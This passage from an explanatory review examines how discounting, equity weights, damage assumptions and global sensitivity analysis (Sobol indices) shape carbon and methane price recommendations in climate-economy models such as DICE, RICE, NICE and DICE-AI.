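| 4% | 51 | 82 | 24% | 36% | 2.9 |
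| 3% | 87 | 128 | 24% | 47% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 170 | 176 | 24% | 64% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 429 | 176 | 24% | 72% | 1.9 |

How stable the advice looks depends heavily on which model output is compared. When the discount rate falls from 5% to 1%, the social cost of carbon rises thirteenfold, the carbon price for 2040 triples, and the share of emissions prevented in 2050 grows by a factor of about 2.4. The advice for 2030 is the same at every rate from 1% to 4%.

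Much of that agreement comes from a factual assumption. Barrage and Nordhaus built a limit into the model: the world can't raise the share of emissions it prevents by more than 12 percentage points every five years. The planners with lower discount rates would all cut emissions faster without this limit. They all reach it in 2030, and the planners at 1% and 2% are still at it in 2040, which is why their carbon prices are identical. If the limit is realistic, a government can act on the 2030 figure without settling the discount rate, but if faster cuts are possible, the agreement is partly an artefact of the assumed limit.

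Lower discount rates also slightly raise emissions at first. Modelled emissions in 2025 are 43.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at a 5% rate and 48.3 billion at 1%. This is probably because the more patient planner invests more, so the economy grows faster before the extra abatement takes effect.

The results also depend on the damage estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus kept their standard discounting but assumed that 3 °C of warming costs 9% of output instead of 3.1%. The social cost of carbon rose from $53 to $132, and warming in 2100 fell to 1.9 °C, about the same as in the run with a 1% discount rate.

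### Reaching the Paris targets by changing the discounting

*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) examines how low the discount rate must be for DICE to recommend the targets of the Paris Agreement. The researchers replaced the climate component of the 2016 version of DICE with FaIR, a simple climate model used in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They ran FaIR in 1,001 versions that all fit the historical record and the IPCC's ranges for key climate variables. They then chose values of ρ and η that made the best policy meet each target. The table gives the median results, with the range that covers 90% of the climate versions in brackets.

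| ρ and η | Near-term discount rate | Social cost of carbon, 2023 ($) | Carbon dioxide reaches net zero | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, 1.45 | 3.1% | 26 (15–44) | 2129 | 2.9 |
| 0.35%, 0.35 | 1.4% | 439 (237–934) | 2077 | 1.7 |
| 0.12%, 0.12 | 0.6% | 1,759 (821–4,434) | 2054 | 1.4 |

The discount rate can therefore move the recommendation across most of the range that governments argue about. The runs also use different paths for other gases and for aerosols, so a small part of the difference isn't due to discounting. In the two stricter cases, the planner again cuts emissions as fast as the model permits in the first few periods.

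These runs are weaker evidence about defensible objectives, because Smith and colleagues chose the parameters only to hit the targets and did not claim that the values made economic sense. An η of 0.12 implies that an extra dollar for someone ten times richer is worth about three quarters as much as a dollar for the poorer person, which hardly anyone would defend. It also changes more than climate policy, because a planner who barely minds inequality between generations makes people save heavily now so that their successors can be much richer. Under the Ramsey rule, the near-term rates in the table imply that consumption per person grows at about 1% a year in the first case, 3% in the second and 4% in the third.

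### Four kinds of discounting in a model with AI

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* applies the test to an economy that AI is changing, using DICE-AI, a model that adds an AI sector to DICE-2023. AI raises productivity and automates work, but its data centres and the growth it causes also add emissions. The main runs use a ρ of 1.1% and an η of 1.35, the averages of the values that economists recommended in a survey. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, the best policy puts the social cost of carbon in 2025 at $53 a tonne. The averages of philosophers' recommended values give $55, Nordhaus's values from 2016 give $40 and Stern's give $118. Peak warming this century ranges from 2.4 °C with Stern's values to 2.9 °C with Nordhaus's.

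In this model, the choice between four published views on discounting changes the cost of carbon about threefold. The choice between two alternative damage functions, drawn from a survey of published estimates, changes it twentyfold, from $29 to $599, and changes peak warming this century from 3.2 °C to 1.8 °C. The main factual dispute, over how much damage warming causes, therefore matters far more here than the choice of discounting.

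The paper also estimates how much of AI's economic benefit the resulting climate damage cancels if governments keep today's weak climate policies. The share is 17% with Nordhaus's discounting and 32% with Stern's. AI remains a net benefit under all four kinds of discounting, although its economic gain, measured as a permanent rise in consumption, varies from under 4% to 47%. Under the higher damage function, however, climate damage equals 106% of the benefit, so AI makes people worse off. The conclusion that AI is a net benefit therefore holds across the value assumptions that the paper tried but not across the factual ones.

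### A climate component that exaggerated the effect

A model's response to the discount rate also depends on when it predicts damage will occur. If damage grows in line with the economy, as it does in DICE, its present value depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. Narrowing that gap from 4% to 1% multiplies the present value of damage 50 years away by about 4, and of damage 100 years away by about 19. A model that predicts warming too late will therefore overstate the effect of the discount rate.

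*The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) compared the climate component of DICE-2016 with the large models that climate scientists use. One test added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air and tracked how much stayed there. Another instantly quadrupled the concentration of carbon dioxide and tracked the temperature. DICE-2016 left too much carbon dioxide in the air and warmed too slowly in response to it. In a future without climate policy, the two errors partly offset each other, so the temperature path looked reasonable.

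Folini and colleagues then kept the equations of DICE-2016 and corrected the parameters. When the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate is around 3%, the old and new versions give almost the same social cost of carbon. At a gap of about 4%, the old figure is 20% too low, and at about 1% it is 30% too high. As the gap narrows from 4% to 1%, the social cost of carbon in DICE-2016 therefore rises by about 1.6 times the factor it should. The error shows up mainly when the discounting changes, so anyone who ran the model only with Nordhaus's usual discounting would have seen little wrong with the carbon price.

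The same fault distorts the effect of η. Folini and colleagues varied η while adjusting ρ to keep average interest rates the same. With growth of 2%, for example, a planner with an η of 2 and a ρ of zero has a discount rate of 4%, and so does a planner with an η of 0.5 and a ρ of 3%. Both are consistent with today's market rates, but growth in DICE slows over time. As it approaches zero, the first planner's discount rate falls towards zero and the second's towards 3%. The planner with the higher η therefore does more about climate change, whereas in the dispute with Stern, where ρ stayed fixed, a higher η meant doing less. In DICE-2016 the social cost of carbon differed by more than 50% between the lowest and highest η, and the planner with the lowest η kept using carbon for about 50 years longer. Both differences were smaller in the corrected model.

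Part of the instability in DICE-2016 that economists attributed to ethics therefore came from the model's climate science. DICE-2023 has a new carbon cycle and temperature response, so the thirteenfold range in its table does not come from the same errors. Barrage and Nordhaus caution that the new carbon cycle needs further review.

### Interactions and the cost of being wrong

Changing only the discounting isolates its effect, but only for one setting of everything else, so a single such run can't show how discounting interacts with other assumptions. In the runs by Smith and colleagues, the highest social cost of carbon in the range given by climate uncertainty is about 3 times the lowest at a discount rate of 3.1%, and more than 5 times at 0.6%. The discount rate, a value assumption, therefore affects how much the facts about the climate matter. In DICE-AI, a factual assumption about growth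 affects how much the discounting matters. With Stern's discounting, the 2025 carbon cost is $118 with slower growth and $76 if AI causes growth on the scale of an industrial revolution. With Nordhaus's, the figures are $40 and $29. Both costs are lower with faster growth even though emissions are higher, plausibly because people in the future are so much richer that their losses count for less.

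Barrage and Nordhaus give a rough indication of how much a government loses by using the wrong carbon price, which a table of carbon prices doesn't show. Under their standard objective, the best policy is worth $107 trillion more than continuing current policies, and a policy that keeps warming below 2 °C is worth $83 trillion more. The 2 °C limit is about as strict as the policy a planner would choose at a discount rate between 1% and 2%. If the standard objective is right, a government that adopts the limit anyway loses $24 trillion, which is over a fifth of the possible gain from climate policy but only about 0.4% of the present value of all future consumption.

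This covers only the mistake of doing too much. To measure the loss from doing too little, a modeller would have to evaluate the policy that is best at a 3.9% discount rate under an objective that discounts at 1%.

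## Climate models run with different welfare weights

DICE represents everyone in each period as one average person, so its results can't depend on who within a generation suffers the damage or who pays to prevent it. A model that divides people into regions or income groups needs a rule for adding up their gains and losses.

### The equity weight

The usual rule multiplies each person's damage in dollars by an equity weight:

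Weight = (average consumption / the person's consumption)^η

Someone who consumes a tenth of the average has a weight of 10 if η is 1, about 32 if η is 1.5, and 100 if η is 2.

The average is only a reference point. An analyst could instead put the consumption of a typical American in the numerator, which would multiply every weight by the same factor and express the total in dollars lost by a typical American.

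### Negishi weights, and leaving weights out

RICE, Nordhaus's regional version of DICE, divides the world into 12 regions. A planner who maximised total welfare and could move consumption freely between regions would equalise consumption across the world. Modellers wanted advice about carbon, so they used Negishi weights to cancel the incentive to redistribute. In their simplest form, these are the reciprocals of the equity weights. If η is 2, the welfare of a region with a tenth of average consumption gets a weight of 1/100, because an extra dollar there would otherwise count 100 times as much as it would at average consumption. A dollar then counts the same everywhere, so the planner gains nothing by moving it.

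Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* that, as a side effect, Negishi weights make it irrelevant which region suffers the damage. They dropped the weights and prohibited transfers between regions instead, which solves the original problem without giving a poor region's welfare less weight than a rich one's.

Many studies avoid the issue by working with average consumption. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) examined 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used equity weights, compared with under 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025. Averaging has the same effect as setting η to zero within each generation, yet studies commonly use a positive η to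 discount future damage. With an η of 2, a dollar lost by someone ten times richer counts as one cent if that person lives in the future, but as a full dollar if they are alive today.

Some economists defend using separate parameters for inequality over time and inequality between people. This position is coherent, but it is a value assumption, and Zito Guerriero and colleagues find that empirical studies rarely argue for it.

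### Three roles for η

If one η applies throughout, it controls three things: aversion to inequality over time, aversion to inequality between people alive together, and aversion to risk. All three come from the same ratio. A dollar of damage to someone in the future counts for

(payer's consumption today / harmed person's consumption)^η

before any pure time preference. Raising η therefore increases the weight on the damage if the harmed person will be poorer than the person who pays to prevent it, and reduces the weight if the harmed person will be richer.

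The table shows this calculation for damage 100 years from now, with everyone's consumption growing 2% a year to about 7.2 times today's level. The poor person consumes a tenth of the average.

| Who pays today | Who is harmed in 100 years | Value of $1 of damage, η = 1 | Value of $1 of damage, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Average person's descendant | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Average person | Poor person's descendant | $1.38 | $1.91 |
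| Poor person | Poor person's descendant | $0.14 | $0.02 |

The first row follows from the Ramsey rule and explains why a higher η usually lowers the carbon price in DICE. In the second row, a century of growth still leaves the poor person's descendant below today's average, so a higher η raises the value of preventing the damage. The third row shows that helping the future poor is not enough to produce this effect if today's poor pay for it.

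Risk also raises the carbon price. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that average consumption falls to half of today's level instead of growing. A dollar of damage to the average person's descendant is then worth about $0.32 at an η of 1 and $0.42 at an η of 2, because the bad future gets a large weight. But Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that analysts commonly average over the possible futures before they apply η. In this example, averaging first gives $0.15 and $0.02, and the effect of risk almost disappears.

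### Who suffers the damage within a region

Even a regional model leaves out most poverty, because it assigns everyone in Africa or China the regional average income. Dennig and colleagues split each of RICE's 12 regions into five income groups and called the result NICE, the Nested Inequalities Climate-Economy model. They kept Nordhaus's values of 1.5% for ρ and 2 for η, took each region's total damage from RICE, and varied only how that damage was divided among the income groups.

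Their example is a region that loses 5% of its income and has two equally large groups, one earning $4,000 a person and the other $40,000. The combined loss for one person from each group is $2,200. The last column applies equity weights to this loss, with an η of 2.

| How the damage falls | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 | $2,000 | $6,700 |
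| In equal amounts | $1,100 | $1,100 | $33,600 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 | $200 | $60,600 |

(The last total is an underestimate, because someone who loses half their income becomes much poorer along the way, and the weight should rise as they do.)

When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price was close to the one RICE gives without inequality inside regions. Dennig and colleagues assumed that the cost of cutting emissions is also proportional to income, so weighting raises costs and benefits by the same factor. When everyone lost the same amount, the price rose considerably. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the price was about as high as RICE gives with Stern's ρ of 0.1% and η of 1. In that case, the poorest fifth of Africans did not get richer over time, even with the policy RICE recommends under Nordhaus's values.

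How damage is divided between rich and poor is a factual assumption, and in the study it changes the advice about as much as the most famous dispute over values does. But this effect depends entirely on a value assumption, because all three distributions would give the same carbon price if η were zero.

The match with Stern also depends on an extreme case, in which the poorer person in the example loses half their income. Dennig and colleagues cite evidence that poor people suffer disproportionately, but they found few numerical estimates. An estimate for tropical storms lies between the proportional and the equal case. The evidence for a carbon price above RICE's is stronger than the evidence for one as high as Stern's.

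### Discounting, inequality and catastrophe compared

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1995 that inequality could reverse the usual effect of η. He argued that climate policy transfers resources from people who are rich now to the descendants of people who are poor now, and that those descendants will probably still be poorer than today's payers. In *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2017) tested this in NICE by varying η from 0 to 3 and also varying who pays for cutting emissions. The results below are for ρ at 2%.

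| Who pays for cuts | Who suffers damage | Effect of a higher η on the carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Everyone equally | Lowers it |
| In proportion to income | In proportion to income | Lowers it |
| In proportion to income | Everyone equally | Lowers it slightly now, raises it later |
| Mostly the rich | Everyone equally | Raises it |
| In proportion to income | Mostly the poor | Raises it |

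The reversal also depends on the rate of pure time preference, ρ. With ρ at 1%, η had little effect on the price, and with ρ at zero, a higher η lowered the price in every case. A planner who doesn't discount future welfare already cuts emissions enough to avoid the worst damage, so giving more weight to the poor mainly means sparing today's poor some of the cost of those cuts.

An instruction to care more about inequality does not determine a single climate policy. Governments partly control who bears the cost. Budolfson and colleagues cite studies in which a carbon tax on its own falls hardest on the poor in rich countries, but leaves everyone except the richest fifth better off if the government shares the revenue equally. The best carbon price may therefore depend on how the government uses the revenue.

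The same study compared how inequality and catastrophic damage affect the best carbon price. In RICE, warming of 4 °C costs a typical region about 4% of output, and 6 °C costs about 8%. Budolfson and colleagues substituted damage functions in which half of output is lost at 6 °C or at 4 °C. With ρ at 2%, η at 2 and damage falling mostly on the poor, the best carbon price hardly changed. The planner was already keeping warming below about 1.5 °C to protect the future poor, and the three damage functions barely differ at such temperatures. Catastrophic damage mattered more when losses were proportional to income, because the planner then allowed more warming. Over the ranges tested, whenever η was at least 1, the price depended more on how costs and damage were distributed than on whether damage was catastrophic.

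That ranking depends on the ranges, and the range for damage runs from proportional to inversely proportional, with little data to narrow it. The model also does not include uncertainty, so it leaves out η's role in risk. The carbon price can be stable even when regret is not. As Budolfson and colleagues note, if governments do much less than the model recommends, the world will reach the temperatures at which the damage functions diverge, and the loss could be very large.

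### Other social welfare functions

All these runs add up well-being and differ only in how they calculate it. Prioritarianism changes the sum by giving extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are badly off. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017) applied it in RICE in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*. They first converted consumption into well-being using η, then transformed well-being with a second parameter, γ (gamma), which sets the degree of priority. When γ is zero, the function is utilitarian. They also had to choose the consumption level at which well-being is zero, and used $500 a year, roughly the extreme poverty line.

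With η and γ both at 1, an extra dollar for someone who consumes $1,000 a year counts about 43 times as much as one for someone who consumes $10,000. Under utilitarianism with the same η, it counts 10 times as much.

Adler and colleagues compared this function, without any pure time preference, with ordinary utilitarianism at a ρ of 1%. Dropping time preference raises the social cost of carbon, while priority for the worse off tends to lower it if the people paying are poorer than the people who will benefit. With γ at 1, this function gave a higher social cost of carbon than utilitarianism whenever η was at least 0.5, though the two results converged as η rose.

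The results also weaken a common argument for pure time preference, that without it the present generation would have to make unreasonable sacrifices. The utilitarian cost of carbon did become extreme when ρ and η were both near zero, and some results in the study exceeded $10,000 a tonne. But even with η at zero, a γ of 0.3 prevented this without discounting anyone's welfare for living later. As the present generation sacrifices more, it becomes worse off, and at some point its claim to priority outweighs the larger benefit to its richer descendants.

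*Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism* (Dietz and Asheim, 2011) uses a welfare function that discounts the future normally when the future is better off than the present, but gives the present no weight when the present is better off. This function agrees with ordinary discounting as long as consumption never falls, but consumption did fall in some of the paper's DICE runs, which included uncertain warming and damage. Strong emission cuts then raised welfare under the new function even with a fairly high discount rate ρ, but did not raise it under ordinary discounting. Reddel's master's thesis, *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation* (2022), found that scoring climate losses separately from total welfare changed RICE's policies more than switching between four ethical theories did.

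### Equity weights and the price of methane

Errickson, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Equity more important in social cost of methane than climate uncertainty*, compared how equity weights and climate uncertainty affect the social cost of methane. They paired each of four simple climate models, fitted to observations since 1850, with each of two economic models, and drew 100,000 sets of climate parameters for each pair. At a constant discount rate of 3%, the average social cost of a tonne of methane was $933, with a 90% range of $471 to $1,570.

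Only one of the economic models, FUND, was run with equity weights, because DICE has no regions. The table gives FUND's results with η at 1.

| Weighting between regions | Social cost of methane ($ a tonne) | 90% range ($) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 658 | 296–1,100 |
| Equity weights, in US dollars of consumption | 8,290 | 4,560–12,900 |
| Equity weights, in sub-Saharan African dollars of consumption | 134 | 74–209 |

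The American figure is about 62 times the African one, although both describe the same loss of welfare from methane. The gap arises because it takes a much larger cut in an American's consumption to match that loss. Errickson and colleagues compare the two figures to the same distance given in miles and in kilometres.

The advice to each region still changes. Without equity weights, the United States and sub-Saharan Africa should each spend up to $658 to prevent a tonne of methane. With them, the limit rises to $8,290 for the United States, nearly 13 times as much, and falls to $134 for sub-Saharan Africa, about a fifth as much. By comparison, the top of the climate range in the unweighted results is less than 4 times the bottom. The title's claim therefore holds for what regions should spend, and it holds more strongly at an η of 1.5, where the limits are $34,100 for the United States and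 $70 for sub-Saharan Africa. In *The future costs of methane emissions*, a commentary on the study, Hammitt also concluded that rich regions should spend much more on cutting methane than poor ones. The limit depends on who pays, so an American company that pays to fix a gas leak in Nigeria should use the American figure.

The estimates also depended on facts outside climate science. With the climate model held fixed, switching from FUND to DICE raised the unweighted cost by about 160%.

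### Several value assumptions in one estimate

In 2024, Prest and colleagues found that equity weights can raise the social cost of carbon dioxide by a factor of eight, according to Zito Guerriero and colleagues. This factor is hard to interpret without knowing the reference person because, as with methane, weighting can raise the cost in an American's dollars and lower it in a poor person's. Zito Guerriero and colleagues expect a larger effect from models that track individuals, since existing weights mostly ignore inequality within countries or regions.

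The damage estimates in climate models also contain welfare weights. Economists often value a death by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. By that method, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report calculations by Bressler (2025) in which giving every life the same value raises the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380. Applying equity weights to deaths as well can raise the estimate by a factor of 50.

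A single estimate therefore combines choices about time, inequality, risk and the value of a life, and a reader can't multiply the separate effects together. Because η changes several of those effects at once, an analyst has to rerun the whole calculation to find the net result.

### Should taxes and transfers do this instead?

Many economists would leave equity weights out of climate policy. They argue that if a government can redistribute income directly, it should choose the climate policy with the largest total gain in dollars and use taxes and transfers to help the poor. In their view, distorting the carbon price to help the poor would waste money that could have made everyone better off. A related defence is the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a policy is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

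The economist Amartya Sen replied that the criterion is either redundant or unacceptable. If the winners pay compensation, everyone gains and the criterion isn't needed to justify the policy. If they don't, the losers have no reason to care that the winners could have paid.

Dennig and colleagues calculated how much redistribution would make weights unnecessary in NICE. They assumed that damage falls equally on everyone in a region, and looked for a flat tax on consumption, shared out equally within each region, that would bring the carbon price back down to the RICE level. The tax had to be 65% in every region and period, even assuming that it doesn't discourage anyone from working. They also tried aid from the four richest regions to the other eight, paid equally to everyone there, but no amount brought the carbon price down to the RICE level.

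The objection holds in a world with very large transfers, but an adviser that sets only a carbon price has to work with the transfers that exist. The lack of larger transfers is also a reason to help poor people now. Budolfson and colleagues quote Schelling's view that once the world's population is divided by income, it becomes "logically absurd to ignore present needs". A model whose planner controls only the carbon price can't show whether money spent on cutting emissions would do more good as aid to people who are poor today.

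## Sensitivity analyses that vary every assumption at once

Most of the runs described so far changed only the discounting, the welfare weights or one fact about the world, so they could miss interactions between assumptions. For example, if an emission does either $500 or $1,500 of damage in 100 years, and the discount rate is either 3% or 1%, the damage has four possible present values.

| Damage in 100 years | Present value at 3% | Present value at 1% |
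|---|---|---|
| $500 | $26 | $185 |
| $1,500 | $78 | $555 |

An analyst who starts at $26 and changes one input at a time finds that the higher damage adds $52 and the lower rate adds $159. Adding both increases to $26 gives $237, but changing both inputs together gives $555, because the effect of each input depends on the value of the other. At a rate of 1%, the higher damage adds $370 instead of $52.

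Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this by representing the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time away from the centre never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. Every point tested lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs its equivalent fills only 0.25% of the space. These gaps would not matter in a linear model, where each input has the same effect everywhere, but climate-economics models are not linear.

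### Sobol indices

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws many combinations, runs the model on each one and measures the variance of the output. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol worked out how to divide that variance among inputs that vary independently, with two numbers for each input.

The first-order index measures what an input does on its own. To calculate it, hold the input at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and repeat this for every value the input can take. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance:

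First-order index of x = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

This is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if somebody fixed x.

The total index adds the interactions that involve x. Here the analyst fixes every input except x, measures the variance that remains, and averages it over the possible settings of the others:

Total index of x = E[Var(y | every input except x)] / Var(y)

If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, the first-order index is 59% for the discount rate and 26% for damage. The remaining 15% comes from their interaction. The total indices are 74% and 41%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

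The shares also depend on how far the analyst lets each input vary. Suppose a model has no interactions, y = 3a + b, and a and b have the same variance. Multiplying an input by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, so a accounts for 90% of the variance in y. If the analyst halves the range of a, its variance falls to a quarter and its share falls to 2.25/3.25, or 69%. Halving the range again reduces the share to 36%, which makes b the more important input even though a unit of a still has three times the effect of a unit of b.

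### The best temperature for 2100

In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021) varied five inputs to a small, DICE-like model of the world economy and applied Sobol's method to find out what drives the choice of a climate target.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Population, growth and baseline emissions | Five standard scenarios |
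| Damage from warming | Low (from DICE-2016), medium, high |
| Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 0.42, 0.62 or 0.82 °C |
| Cost of cutting emissions | Low, medium, high |
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 0.1%, 1.5% or 3% |

For each of the 405 combinations of these values, a solver found the path of carbon prices that maximised discounted welfare, and the researchers recorded the resulting warming in 2100. The damage function accounted for 58% of the variance in that temperature, the discount rate for 15%, the cost of cutting emissions for 14%, and the climate's response to emissions for about 2%. The scenarios and the interactions between assumptions accounted for the rest.

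On these figures, the discount rate matters about a quarter as much as the damage function. But the 15% share covers only ρ, which is one part of the objective. The main analysis kept η at about 1 and treated the world as a single economy, so it could not include welfare weights. The result changed little in a check that used pairs of ρ and η from an expert survey.

The 15% is also an average over very different cases. When van der Wijst and his co-authors fixed damage at its medium or high level, ρ and the cost of cutting emissions were the main causes of the remaining variance. With medium damage, the best temperature ranged from 1.1 to 3.5 °C depending on those two inputs. With low damage and a ρ of 3%, the planner did little to cut emissions, and the choice of socio-economic scenario mattered most. How much the objective matters therefore depends on facts about damage that researchers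 have not settled.

In a second set of runs, the planner had to keep total emissions within a budget of 1,344 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C. The output was now the carbon price needed to stay within the budget. The cost of cutting emissions caused by far the most variance in that price. With that cost fixed at its medium level, the discount rate, the damage function and the socio-economic scenario contributed about equally.

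The new ranking is due more to the budget than to the switch from a temperature to a price. In the runs without a budget, the damage function also dominated the variance in the carbon price, accounting for 45–60% of it, while the cost of cutting emissions accounted for about 10%. Once a budget fixes how much the world may emit, the discount rate mainly affects when the cuts happen. If the planner ignores damage and only minimises costs, reducing ρ from 3% to 1.5% almost doubles the initial carbon price, and reducing it to 0.1% almost doubles it again. A lower ρ makes the carbon price higher at first and lower later, so the price paths cross. They almost coincide around 2070, and an analyst who looked only at that year would conclude that the discount rate hardly matters.

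In the same runs, keeping to the budget avoided more damage than it cost in 95% of the combinations with medium or high damage, which included all three values of ρ. With low damage, it did so in only 40%. The case for a 2 °C limit over no climate policy is therefore much less sensitive to ρ than the exact temperature a planner would choose.

### Three analyses of DICE

Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, ran two global sensitivity analyses of the 2007 version of DICE. The first varied eight inputs that Nordhaus had selected as the major uncertainties, using his distributions. The damage coefficient, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and productivity growth had the most influence on the social cost of carbon. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the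 variance in emissions in 2105. The eight inputs did not include ρ or η, so this analysis could attribute variance only to factual inputs.

The second analysis varied all 51 inputs by up to 10% above or below their standard values in 10,000 runs. It ranked the inputs by how much fixing each one shifts the whole distribution of an output, on average. Unlike a Sobol index, this measure does not rely on variance to summarise a lopsided distribution.

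| Output | Most influential input | Rank of η | Rank of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Response of output to capital | 4 | 9 |
| Best carbon tax, 2015 | Exponent in the damage function | 4 | 10 |
| Emissions, 2105 | Exponent in the damage function | 11 | 15 |
| Temperature, 2105 | Initial productivity | 19 | 29 |
| Total discounted welfare | η | 1 | 6 |

None of Nordhaus's eight inputs was the most influential for any output. Anderson and colleagues concluded that analysts should vary every input before deciding which ones to leave out.

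They also took the last row as support for the view that the choice of discounting is of primary importance. But that row is weak evidence about advice. Changing η changes the welfare number that the formula assigns to any given level of consumption, so much of η's influence on total welfare may come from a change of scale. The carbon tax is a better guide to how η affects policy, and η ranked fourth there.

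Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, held fixed three policies that DICE had already optimised and used Sobol's method to see how the damages and abatement costs of each varied with the model's inputs. Reed (2012), in *Sobols Method and the Dice Model*, had described such an analysis with 31 inputs and more than 8 million sets of assumptions.

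Interactions were again substantial, and they changed over time and from one policy to another. The cost of aggressive emission cuts depended mainly on how many countries took part and on renewable energy. Butler and colleagues thought damages should have responded more to the climate and carbon-cycle inputs, and they treated the weak response as a flaw in the model. Because the policies stayed fixed, the results show how well a given policy performs if the facts turn out differently, but not how far a different objective would change the recommendation. A new discount rate, for example, could change only the present value of the same costs.

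The third analysis, by Alena Miftakhova, appeared as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies* (2020) and then as a longer article, *Global sensitivity analysis for optimal climate policies* (2021). It reduces the computation needed to calculate the indices. A standard method needs N × (n + 2) runs for n inputs and a sample of size N, so 51 inputs and a sample of 10,000 would take 530,000 runs. Miftakhova instead approximated DICE with a set of polynomials (polynomial chaos expansion), from which the indices can be calculated with little computation. Like Anderson and colleagues, she concluded that only an analysis that covers all the inputs, over their whole ranges, gives a trustworthy picture. She also found that global results agree with what economists had derived from the equations, provided the analyst treats the model's structure carefully.

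### Why the analyses disagree

The ranges explain much of the disagreement. In the runs by van der Wijst and his co-authors, the highest ρ is 30 times the lowest, while in the 51-input analysis ρ varies only from 1.35% to 1.65%. With growth of 2% a year, the discount rate in the 51-input analysis stays between about 5% and 6% even when ρ and η are both at the top or bottom of their ranges, far above Stern's 1.4%. Anderson and colleagues called the 10% width arbitrary and got consistent results with 5% and 20%. But all three versions give every input the same percentage range, so they treat a disputed value like ρ as no more uncertain than one that economists can estimate from data. The resulting ranking shows which inputs the model responds to most strongly, as the coefficient of 3 does in the toy case, but not how uncertain each input is.

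An earlier analysis by Lamontagne and colleagues had attributed much less of the uncertainty to damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Van der Wijst and his co-authors also explained this disagreement by pointing out that the earlier analysis had used much narrower ranges for both.

A regression in *Meta-emulation* (2025) shows how easily the ranking of assumptions can change with the ranges chosen for them. Raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the median social cost of carbon by $66 a tonne of carbon. If warming of 2.5 °C costs an extra 1% of world output, the median rises by $20. If both effects are roughly constant, a range of three points for ρ matters about as much as a range of ten points for damage. With ρ's range kept at three points, ρ therefore ranks first if the range for damage is five points, but second if it is fifteen.

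Unlike a variance share, the regression also shows how ρ affects each end of the distribution. Raising ρ by one point lowers the 5th percentile of the social cost of carbon by $11 and the 95th percentile by $329. A lower ρ therefore raises the estimate and makes very high values more likely, because it gives more weight to the distant future, where uncertainty is greatest.

These analyses also usually vary the inputs of only one model, although the choice of model matters too. At a near-term discount rate of 2.5%, Smith and colleagues got a social cost of carbon of $84 a tonne of carbon dioxide, while Rennert and colleagues, using a model called GIVE, got $118. No analysis of either model alone would show this gap, though it is well below the roughly fivefold increase that Smith and colleagues found when they lowered the rate from 2.5% to 1.4%.

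### The critique of the Stern Review

Soon after the Stern Review called for strong early cuts in emissions, the economist John Quiggin wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* (2006) that varying the Review's assumptions quickly shows that the pure rate of time preference is the crucial one. Four years later, Saltelli and d'Hombres argued in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* that neither side of the dispute had shown this. According to Anderson and colleagues, Saltelli and d'Hombres objected mainly that the Review's team and its critics had relied on varying one input at a time.

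Saltelli and d'Hombres also made a more serious accusation, that both sides had taken highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value in calculations covering two centuries (recounted in Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012, *What do I make of your Latinorum?*). Each side therefore appeared to be using a model to support a position it already held. On this view, if every input had been given a range that reflected its real uncertainty, the results would have varied too widely to support either recommendation.

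The objection to the method is sound, but it doesn't undermine every result in the dispute. Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's ρ and η to test whether those two parameters could explain Stern's high carbon price, and that test did not require varying the other assumptions. Showing that ρ and η mattered more than the assumptions about damage or growth would require a global analysis.

Modellers have defended themselves against similar accusations about motives. In PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, one modeller suggests that scientists who assess only part of the uncertainty may simply lack computing power, time or statistical expertise. The writer also thinks that explaining the benefits of sensitivity analysis would persuade more modellers than accusing them would.

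Poor practice extends beyond climate economics. In a 2017 review, Saltelli and colleagues examined 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity or uncertainty analysis from 19 fields. In 57 of them (20%), researchers varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, the reviewers could not tell what method the researchers used or whether the model was linear. Excluding those papers raises the flawed share to 37%, and counting them all as flawed raises it to 65%. The 20% figure is the safest, because an unclear description doesn't prove that the analysis was wrong.

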